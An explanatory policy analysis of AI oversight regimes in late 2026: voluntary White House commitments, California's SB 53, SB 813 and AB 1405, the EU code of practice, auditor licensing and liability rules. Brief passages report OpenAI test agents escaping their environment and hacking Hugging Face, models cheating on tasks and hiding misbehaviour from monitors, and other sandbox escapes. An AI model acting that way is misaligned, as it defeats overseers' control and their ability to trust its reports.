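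Companies' earlier commitments to the White House show how much such backing depends on who holds office. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments that included internal and external security testing, and 16 companies eventually joined. Some later reported progress, although it was unclear whether the pledge had caused it. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked all 16 whether they would keep their promises. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Declining to comment does not mean that a company abandoned its promise, but the answer was in doubt because the commitments were not binding.

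### The December deadlines

The Accord originally set no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House announced a timetable (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from reaching other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 each is to have "minimum internal standards" for its controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

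These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, but they do not specify what the auditor will do. Stan (2026) observed on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can take a few months, so a board committee that meets by the end of January may have only preliminary findings to discuss, or none.

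The order of the deadlines is also odd. Companies must hire the auditor a month before they must have the minimum standards in place, so the two sides may agree a contract before anyone knows what the auditor will measure against. This could work well if a company lets its auditor criticise the draft standards, but a company could also write the standards to suit the audit it has already agreed to pay for. Because the standards are "internal", six companies could meet the January deadline with six different documents, and an auditor's approval would mean something different for each.

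Government advice on what the standards should contain may come too late for the first versions. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. If the findings lead the government to expect something specific of auditors, the companies will have to revise what they adopted in January.

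### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

A public promise can have legal consequences even if the document containing it has no legal force. American consumer law forbids businesses to deceive the public, and a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may break that law. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law at the federal level, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over potentially unfair or deceptive practices. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force. A signatory that publicly announced an independent audit and then did not hire an auditor would risk enforcement action.

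In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from what should have been an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its safety promises were deceptive and that it was developing models that cheated on tasks and tried to hide their misbehaviour from monitors, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and asks the court to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, and that it had since published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

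The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the flawed environment in which OpenAI chose to test dangerous models. This argument concerns negligence as much as broken promises, and a court will have to decide how much care the company owed. General consumer law gives the court little guidance on how securely a developer should run a test. The individual penalties under that law are also small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the total will depend on how the court counts violations.

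Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year before the Accord, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) says that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law therefore requires a "large frontier developer" to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. If the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state has to show that the company did not do what its framework said, but not that this misled a customer or harmed anyone.

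The law applies to few companies. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the protections that follow from those thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company.

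For each topic, however, the law requires only that the framework describe how the developer "approaches" it. One topic is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require developers to use third parties, and a company that rarely does could apparently comply by describing its limited practice accurately. When a developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill required audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. California's two laws of 2026 address auditors again.

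Without auditors, the state relies largely on employees and the public to report violations. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating its framework. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that members of the public can report incidents but cannot bring such a suit.

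The duty to report incidents has gaps too. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. A model that escapes and hacks another company without injuring anyone might still qualify under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies and the state could easily disagree about whether an escape qualifies.

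Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and any failure to meet that document becomes a violation of state law. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against developers that choose to follow it. The Office must withdraw the designation if the document stops meeting the conditions, but SB 53 sets no comparable minimum standard for developers' own safety frameworks.

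Supporters defend SB 53's modest demands. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices, and contrasts it with an earlier bill that would have created new liability and required developers to be able to shut models down. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and supporters called it a critical first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The case for flexibility is good while nobody knows which safeguards work best. A legislature that fixed detailed thresholds in 2025 would probably have had to rewrite them within a year.

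Some critics of California's SB 53 think it is too weak. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies have to say what they are doing but don't have to prove that it works, and argues that such a law would have made Chernobyl look regulated without preventing the disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law provides transparency but considers transparency alone insufficient. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz instead warned that any state laws would burden AI companies too heavily, and pressed for a federal law to block them, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. That objection is stronger against many different state laws than against SB 53 alone, which mostly requires large companies to follow commitments they wrote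 themselves.

### The incentive to promise less

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers each release 20 model versions a year and skip outside testing on two of them. The first promised in its framework to have every version tested, so it faces penalties of up to $2 million if each missed test counts as a separate violation. The second promised outside testing "where appropriate" and probably owes nothing for the same conduct.

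The maximum penalty of $2 million is 0.4% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. Such a low cap gives companies only a fairly weak incentive to be vague, but also little financial reason to obey. Raising it would not solve the problem, because a maximum a hundred times higher would give the first company equally strong reasons to do the missing tests and to delete the promise. Larger penalties work well only when the company cannot reduce its exposure by rewriting the rule, so someone else must set at least a minimum standard.

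SB 53 somewhat discourages developers from weakening their safety frameworks. A developer must publish a framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so journalists, customers and rivals can compare the old text with the new. But the law gives no official the job of judging whether the justification is good or the framework strict enough, so a developer can legally lower its standards if it is willing to be criticised.

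The same incentive may affect what companies say elsewhere. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A commenter on the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that this gives companies a reason to say less about risk, including in podcasts and blog posts. The commenter was unsure whether the law as a whole would have that effect, since other parts of it compel disclosure. The exception should protect an honest researcher who turns out to be wrong, but a cautious company lawyer may still prefer that the researcher say nothing.

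SB 53 has certainly increased uptake of safety frameworks, since every company it covers must now have one, but there is little direct evidence on whether it has made the frameworks weaker or stronger. METR's count from December 2025, the month before the law took effect, provides a baseline. If a later count found capability thresholds or conditions for halting development in fewer of the same companies' frameworks, that would suggest the companies were withdrawing promises that had become enforceable. Even then, the law's effect would be hard to isolate, because European duties had begun a few months earlier and competition between developers was intensifying.

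OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is to attribute safety improvements to SB 53. The company said it was strengthening its controls on agents, isolating its test environments better and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. These are improvements, at least on paper, but the public embarrassment or the close interest of regulators could have produced them without SB 53.

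Brundage argues that governing frontier AI requires standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do. SB 53 provides a modest incentive and some evidence, but leaves the standard to each company. The Accord is meant to provide evidence from auditors, but has so far produced no shared standard or penalty. Brundage would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violating a specific set of standards while encouraging them to report mistakes honestly. That encouragement matters because a company that expects a fine for every mistake it admits will not look as hard for them. The European Union has come closest to providing all three, although not in the way Brundage would choose for American companies.

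### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts the basic duties in law and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate those models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act required the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to arrange for a code explaining how to meet these duties. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules itself, so companies that disliked the drafts could not expect to escape the duties by making the process fail.

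Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code and wrote several versions. Around a thousand participants commented, including developers, academics, civil society groups and national officials. The AI Office received the final text in July 2025. On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way for companies to show compliance. Developers thus heavily influenced the content, but unlike the Accord's signatories, they did not decide the final text.

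The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, consider a fixed list of dangers that includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and report on each model before release. Signatories still define their own risk tiers, but they must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and they cannot drop a listed danger from their framework for convenience.

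Signing the code is voluntary. Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Signing mainly makes it easier to demonstrate compliance. A signatory can point to the code, while a company that stays out has to show by some other adequate means that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets fines. Formal European standards will eventually offer a stronger legal benefit, because a company that meets them will be presumed to comply with the Act.

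The code is stricter than SB 53 on outside evaluation, but it allows two exceptions. Signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they looked for suitable evaluators early and could not find any. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, although it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply. The requirement also applies only to models, so it is narrower than the whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

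The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

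These fines are for breaches of the Act rather than the code, so developers have less incentive to promise little. A signatory that writes a vague framework still has the same legal duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and it may lose the benefit of having signed. Meta, which refused to sign, has that duty too. In California, by contrast, what a company can be punished for depends largely on what it wrote in its own framework. The European arrangement still depends on officials who are willing to tell a developer that its risk tiers are too lenient, and who understand the models well enough to defend that judgment against the company's experts.

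## Government licensing of private AI auditors

A government that licenses private AI auditors assesses the auditors, who then assess the models. It therefore needs less technical knowledge than European officials, who have to understand frontier models well enough to argue with the companies that build them. American lawmakers have mostly pursued licensing through independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems or developers. California adopted a voluntary version in September 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of some frontier developers.

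### How the design works

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and promotes it to lawmakers, describes it as a competitive market of verifiers whom the government can hold to account. In its full form the design has five steps:

1. The government states the outcome it wants, such as adequate protection against catastrophic risk, and leaves the tests out of the law.
2. Private bodies apply for a licence. Each has to show that it is competent and independent, and explain how it would find out whether a developer has achieved the outcome.
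3. Each licensed body develops its own tests and revises them as models change.
4. A developer engages one of these bodies, which examines its models or practices and reports what it finds.
5. The government checks how well the body's verdicts hold up, and revokes its licence if the work proves poor.

Suppose the required outcome is that a model not give novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon. One IVO might recruit novices and measure how much better they do at harmless laboratory tasks with the model than without it. Another might have virologists question the model and grade its answers, which is cheaper and faster, though an expert can misjudge what would help a beginner. The law does not require either method, so the government could license both bodies and later revoke either license if models that body had cleared turned out to help novices.

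The first version of California's SB 813 came close to this design. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to present a plan for keeping the risk from the models it certified to an acceptable level. The plan had to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape. Once designated, the organization would have certified models and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements. Certification would also have given developers some protection in lawsuits, but legislators later removed that provision.

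Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a legislature that tries to write perfect rules will end up with rules that are hard to update. An independent verification organisation (IVO) could replace an outdated test within days. Competition might also reward IVOs that find quicker or less intrusive methods, but it might equally reward those that are easy to satisfy, so the design relies heavily on the government's power to revoke licences.

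That power is hard to use well against catastrophic risks, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful IVO and a careless one each clear ten models a year, and each model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careful IVO cleared it and a 2% chance if the careless one did. After five years and 50 models each, the careful IVO has a 61% chance of a clean record (0.99^50), and the careless one has a 36% chance (0.98^50). A government that judged them only by catastrophes would often leave the careless IVO in business and would sometimes punish the careful one for bad luck.

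Smaller failures give officials more evidence for judging IVOs. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. After each escape, officials could ask whether the developer's IVO had examined the environment and noticed the flaw. They would need technical knowledge to evaluate the answer, so licensing reduces but does not eliminate the expertise a government needs.

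The wording of the outcome matters just as much, because "adequate" and "acceptable" leave open how much risk is too much. If the law doesn't specify a limit, each IVO decides. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the developer. Moving it to an independent auditor is an improvement, but the public still has no say, and two licensed IVOs could reach different conclusions about the same model.

### Voluntary designation in California

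Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office described them as the country's first standards for independent audits of AI. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the article's headline. SB 813, written by Senator Jerry McNerney, passed its final state Senate vote 37 to 0. By then legislators had dropped the certificates for models and a state commission on AI standards from later drafts.

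The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), puts the state's Government Operations Agency in charge of designating IVOs. An applicant submits its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise on staff, manages its conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies a market rate, but its fee may not depend on the result. The law sets no limit on the number of IVOs.

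Applicants therefore propose their own tests, as in the full design, but California's SB 813 does not state how safe those tests must show a model to be. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups could agree on a demanding standard, but the criteria concern who is fit to audit, and the agency has no duty to decide what test result is good enough.

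The definition of an audit narrows the law further. A "covered" audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version, analysed by the California State Assembly, also counted assessments against "an advanced safety standard", but the final text does not. The most relevant state law for frontier developers is SB 53, so even a careful covered audit by an IVO might establish only that a developer had kept its own modest promises. The IVO could still offer broader assessments, and its official designation would probably make those more credible too.

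SB 813 lists six matters that the agency must take into account in its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in applications, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
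- lapses in cybersecurity

None of these refers directly to harm caused by a system the IVO had approved. The agency could read the clause on competence to cover an auditor that repeatedly missed serious faults, but it may struggle to notice such an auditor. Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report that summarises its standards and methods and describes changes in its governance, its funding and the information in its application. The report need not contain any findings about the companies the IVO audited. An earlier draft would have required IVOs to report whether existing evaluations and safeguards were adequate for the risks they had observed.

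Developers have only modest reasons to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the law firm summary published by Mondaq, the phrase's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A state designation may also help customers and insurers tell competent auditors from incompetent ones.

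To limit what companies can claim from that designation, the state requires the agency to publish a statement that its criteria are not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model. The disclaimer does not cover the IVO, whose expertise the state vouches for. Customers could easily miss this distinction when a developer announces that a state-designated organisation has examined its model.

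SB 813 also requires the agency to accept, as far as practicable, audits that companies have already commissioned for similar requirements, if those audits also meet California's. Mondaq mentions ISO 42001, the management standard, as a possible source of savings, although a company would first have to identify where the two sets of requirements differ, and the differences could be large for a frontier model.

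### Compulsory registration of auditors

AB 1405, written by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to a much wider group. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If an audit concerned compliance with state law, a bank's AI auditor would have to register just as a frontier developer's would.

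Auditors do not have to pass a test of ability to register. They pay a fee and provide their contact details, any accreditations, a description of their services in at most 500 words, and a list of the California laws under which they conduct audits. They also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The law lists no grounds for rejecting an applicant who provides all this. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement by California, so a careful reader will not take a registration number as a mark of quality. Auditors must still display the number on their advertising.

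The rules for auditors' conduct after registration are more demanding than those for registering. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards to the extent that appropriate ones exist, a condition that greatly limits this requirement for frontier models. They may not audit their own work, or a company with which they have a financial or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the previous 12 months cannot take part.

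Legislators were less strict about movement in the other direction, from auditor to audited company. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends. Many may be tempted, because the field has few experts and a handful of wealthy employers. However, the longer ban might have discouraged specialists from becoming auditors at all.

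The audit report must cover the scope, the results, the evidence behind them and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. The auditor must also report whether the company followed its internal safety standards that fall within the audit's scope, and must list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access. This list makes it harder for a company to present a test of one chatbot as an examination of all its systems. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 requires neither of them to publish it or send it to the state.

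Members of the public, including an auditor's staff, can report misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement body. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. After 2028, removal would end an auditor's business in covered audits, a much heavier penalty than losing a voluntary designation.

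The law treats licensed accountants who comply with their profession's own standards as having met its rules on independence and, with some conditions, on the content of reports. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Large accounting firms can therefore enter the market under rules they already know. Their experience in checking records and controls suits compliance audits, but they would need to hire other specialists to judge whether a model could, for example, help someone attack a power grid.

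It may be hard to tell which work needs registration. When a developer asks outsiders to test a new model for dangerous abilities, the testing is not necessarily a covered audit. But it may help establish compliance with state law if the developer's safety framework promises such tests and SB 53 requires the developer to follow the framework. Cautious evaluators will probably register to avoid disputes over whether their work is covered.

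### Faster deadlines and stronger proposals

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them sooner. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires it to publish the requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and to open the registry of auditors by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029, because a governor cannot change the date on which a statutory ban takes effect. Registration will therefore be voluntary for the first 13 months.

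Even the faster timetable is slower than that of the White House Accord, whose signatories promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026. Those companies will choose their auditors at least four months before California sets its criteria for designating auditors. The firms they choose will gain experience and access that their rivals lack, and may be the strongest applicants when the agency starts accepting applications.

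The order also asked for advice on a much stronger system. One option was to place IVOs permanently inside the laboratories of large frontier developers to conduct periodic audits and evaluations. Another was to have outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments against standards that an IVO had judged adequate. The second option would have given a private auditor authority over both the standards and the testing.

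The resulting report, which the Government Operations Agency prepared with outside experts, instead recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. Officials would then see evidence which the September laws allow companies to withhold.

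CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the state could revoke the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) that lacked independence or technical expertise. The experts also advised the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, and to take the power to shut down a model in an emergency. The state could then act if an IVO warned of an imminent danger.

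These proposals would bring California closer to the full IVO design than SB 813 did, and would make it stricter in one respect. With a public baseline, IVOs would compete over how to measure safety but could not compete by accepting more danger than the state allows. However, officials would again have to write and update standards for a fast-changing technology, a task the IVO model was supposed to spare them. They could keep the baseline fairly general, but a more general baseline would leave more for the IVOs to decide.

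The proposals are not yet law. In late November, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reported that Newsom wanted the Legislature to pass them within 30 days, before he left office. On 1 December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that Newsom planned another order to let agencies begin preparing. Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately. With new legislators taking their seats on 7 December, governor-elect Xavier Becerra was more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call one. Becerra has promised to put independent verification into law.

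### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its five original co-sponsors included Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Scott Franklin. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the sponsors drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

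A developer's duties under the bill depend on its size. They include publishing information about models, managing risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill follows the IVO design closely. Congress would set a single outcome, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and hold both developers and their auditors to it. The government would license competing IVOs, let each improve its methods and revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate in practice.

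Compulsory audits would reach developers with something to hide, which have little reason to hire an IVO under SB 813. A legal duty to be audited would also guarantee every licensed IVO a market. Licensing decisions would then matter more, because developers could meet the duty by hiring a weak IVO that the government had approved.

Fathom strongly supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's limited power to act early is a serious weakness, because an auditor's most useful finding is likely to be a fault that is worrying but not yet an emergency. For example, an IVO might find that a developer stores a model's weights on a poorly protected server. If the government can intervene only once a theft is about to lead to disaster, it may be unable to make the developer secure the server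 in time.

The bill's prospects at the end of 2026 are poor. A bill lapses if Congress has not passed it when its term ends in early January, and supporters then have to reintroduce it. Trump has also ruled out federal regulation of AI. Wiblin judged in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Congress did not yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of rules like California's. Unlike those rules, the FRONTIER Act offers AI companies a single national system, which could win it support that a purely restrictive bill would lack.

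### Pilots, studies and audit duties in other states

Connecticut has chosen a pilot with up to five IVOs. The small number suits an experiment because officials can examine each applicant closely and compare the results. But if one of the five performs badly and the other four are busy, officials may hesitate to revoke its licence and lose a fifth of the approved auditors. The cap also limits competition from new IVOs. California avoids both problems by setting no cap, but may end up with more IVOs than its agency can supervise.

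Virginia's General Assembly decided to study the idea before adopting it. Its *Chapter 426* directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The commission had to consider whether identifiable and measurable metrics exist for AI risk, how well current methods measure the effectiveness of safeguards, what other states do and how much the system would cost. It had to examine licensing, and which state agency could run it, only if it favoured a framework.

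It is sensible to develop good metrics before licensing auditors. If nobody can measure the outcome a government cares about, competition between auditors will not produce good measurements, and officials will have no reliable way to tell which licence to revoke. The counterargument is that methods improve through use, so a state that waits for good metrics before it licenses anyone may wait a long time. A pilot such as Connecticut's is a reasonable compromise if the state collects enough information to learn from it.

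Illinois lawmakers considered an audit requirement in SB 315. Such a requirement creates demand for auditors but does not by itself ensure that competent ones exist. California has regulated the supply of auditors without requiring any developer to use them. The two measures work best together. If audits are required before auditors are licensed, developers may have to hire whoever is available, but if licensing comes first, auditors may not invest in expertise for customers who might never appear.

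The two Californian laws, the state's November proposals and the federal bill combine these elements in different ways.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | California's November proposals | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Enacted | Enacted | Recommendations and draft bills | House bill |
| Compulsory or voluntary | Voluntary for auditors and developers | Auditors must register from 2029; developers need no audit | Compulsory for major developers | Compulsory, with duties that depend on a developer's size |
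| Who writes the test | Each IVO proposes its methods | Each auditor, using recognised standards where they exist | The state sets baseline standards and IVOs turn them into tests | Congress sets the outcome and IVOs develop the methods |
| Number of auditors | No cap | No cap | Several licensed IVOs | Several competing IVOs |
| Reward | Courts may consider the audit | Auditors may sell covered audits | Developers meet a legal duty | Developers meet a legal duty |
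| Grounds for revocation | Six matters, including conflicts of interest and doubtful competence | Any violation of the law, after notice | Too little independence or expertise | Work that does not hold up in practice |

### When governments endorse different auditors

If several governments license auditors, a developer may need several audits of the same model. The Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, has objected to the prospect of different governments endorsing different auditors. The fees are probably the smallest part of the problem. Four audits a year would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lightest grade of audit. That is at most about 0.5% of revenue for a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold.

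Duplicate audits also create problems that are harder to solve with money. Few people can evaluate a frontier model well, and while they repeat a colleague's work for another state, they can't examine something new. Deeper audits also give outsiders access to confidential records and perhaps to a model's internals, so each additional auditor is another possible source of leaks. This is why SB 813's attention to auditors' cybersecurity matters.

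Governments may also want auditors to look for different things. Virginia's study concerned standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, which could include harm from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. The FRONTIER Act is limited to catastrophic risk, and California's covered audits concern compliance with California's laws. An auditor could examine a company once and write three reports, but only if it planned the work to cover all three subjects. The reports might reach opposite conclusions without any of them being wrong, and the developer would naturally advertise the most flattering one.

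One reply to the objection is that states can coordinate without giving up their own schemes. SB 813 already directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept suitable work done for others. The same organisation could also hold licences from several states, which would work well where the requirements are similar. Where they differ, accepting another state's audits could lead to scheme shopping, in which a developer uses an IVO licensed by the most lenient state and presents its report everywhere else. California's condition that an outside audit must meet the state's own requirements guards against this if the agency checks that each audit does.

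Licensing by several states also gives regulators a chance to catch each other's mistakes about an auditor, which a single national regulator would not have. If California suspended an IVO for concealing a conflict of interest, officials in other states would have good reason to look at the same organisation. This depends on states sharing what they learn, which is difficult if audit reports stay with the companies that paid for them.

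The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to replace the patchwork with uniform national standards, including for audits. Newsom has also called for national rules, but only "robust" ones. National licences would spare developers from repeating audits and would cover companies wherever they are based. They would also probably leave little room for SB 813 and AB 1405, or for stricter laws that California might pass in 2027. Whether that would make the public safer depends on how strict the federal standard is and how willing federal officials are to revoke licences. Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states require more, but companies would then get less of the uniformity they want.

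Timing is another reason to let the states continue for now. Even on its accelerated timetable, California needs almost eight months from the signing of SB 813 just to publish its criteria for IVOs. If a federal law cancelled state schemes on the day it passed, developers could spend a year or more without any licensed auditor while a federal agency wrote its own criteria. Congress could avoid this by keeping state licences valid until the first federal IVOs were operating.

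Another possible solution is for California to accept federal auditor licences, as SB 53 already allows it to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. A federally licensed IVO could work in California as long as the federal licence was about as demanding as the state's. Developers would then need only one audit, and California could withdraw its acceptance if a later administration relaxed the federal standard.

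## Legal and commercial rewards for certified companies

California's SB 813 gives developers little reason to volunteer for an audit, so a voluntary scheme probably needs a better reward. A government can make it harder for injured people to win damages from a certified company, or it can let certified companies sell in markets closed to others. American proposals have concentrated on protection from lawsuits, while the European Union relies mainly on access to its market.

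### One injury claim under five rewards

Suppose a criminal uses a developer's model to write malware and releases the malware into a hospital's network. Monitors fail, and a patient suffers brain damage. She sues the developer for negligence. The model had a safety certificate at the time of the attack. But an internal message shows that engineers had known for six weeks about an easy way around the filter that should have stopped the criminal, and had put off fixing it.

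If certificates had no legal weight, the patient would have to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. All three are hard to prove, and the developer would blame the criminal and perhaps the hospital's poor security. A certificate mainly affects the argument about reasonable care, and a legislature can give it more or less weight.

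| Reward | What the developer must show | What the patient must prove | Effect of the internal message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | That an audit took place | Negligence, as before | The jury weighs it against the audit |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | That the model held a certificate | Negligence, starting with evidence that overcomes the presumption | It probably overcomes the presumption |
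| Affirmative defence | That the model held a certificate when the injury happened | That an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct | It shows delay, which is probably not enough |
| Immunity from suit | The same, at the start of the case | That an exception applies, perhaps before she can demand internal records | She may never see it |
| Access to a market or public contracts | Nothing in this case | Negligence, as before | It counts as much as it would without a certificate |

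The presumption of reasonable care protects certified companies less than its name suggests, because a claimant already has to prove carelessness. It mostly hurts claimants who suspect carelessness but have no documents to support their case.

How easily a developer can use an affirmative defence depends on what it has to prove. If it must show that it met the certifier's standard on the day of the attack, the unrepaired filter might defeat the defence. If it only has to produce a certificate, the defence is nearly as good as immunity. Immunity is still better for the developer because it ends the case early, before the developer has paid for a trial or handed over its messages.

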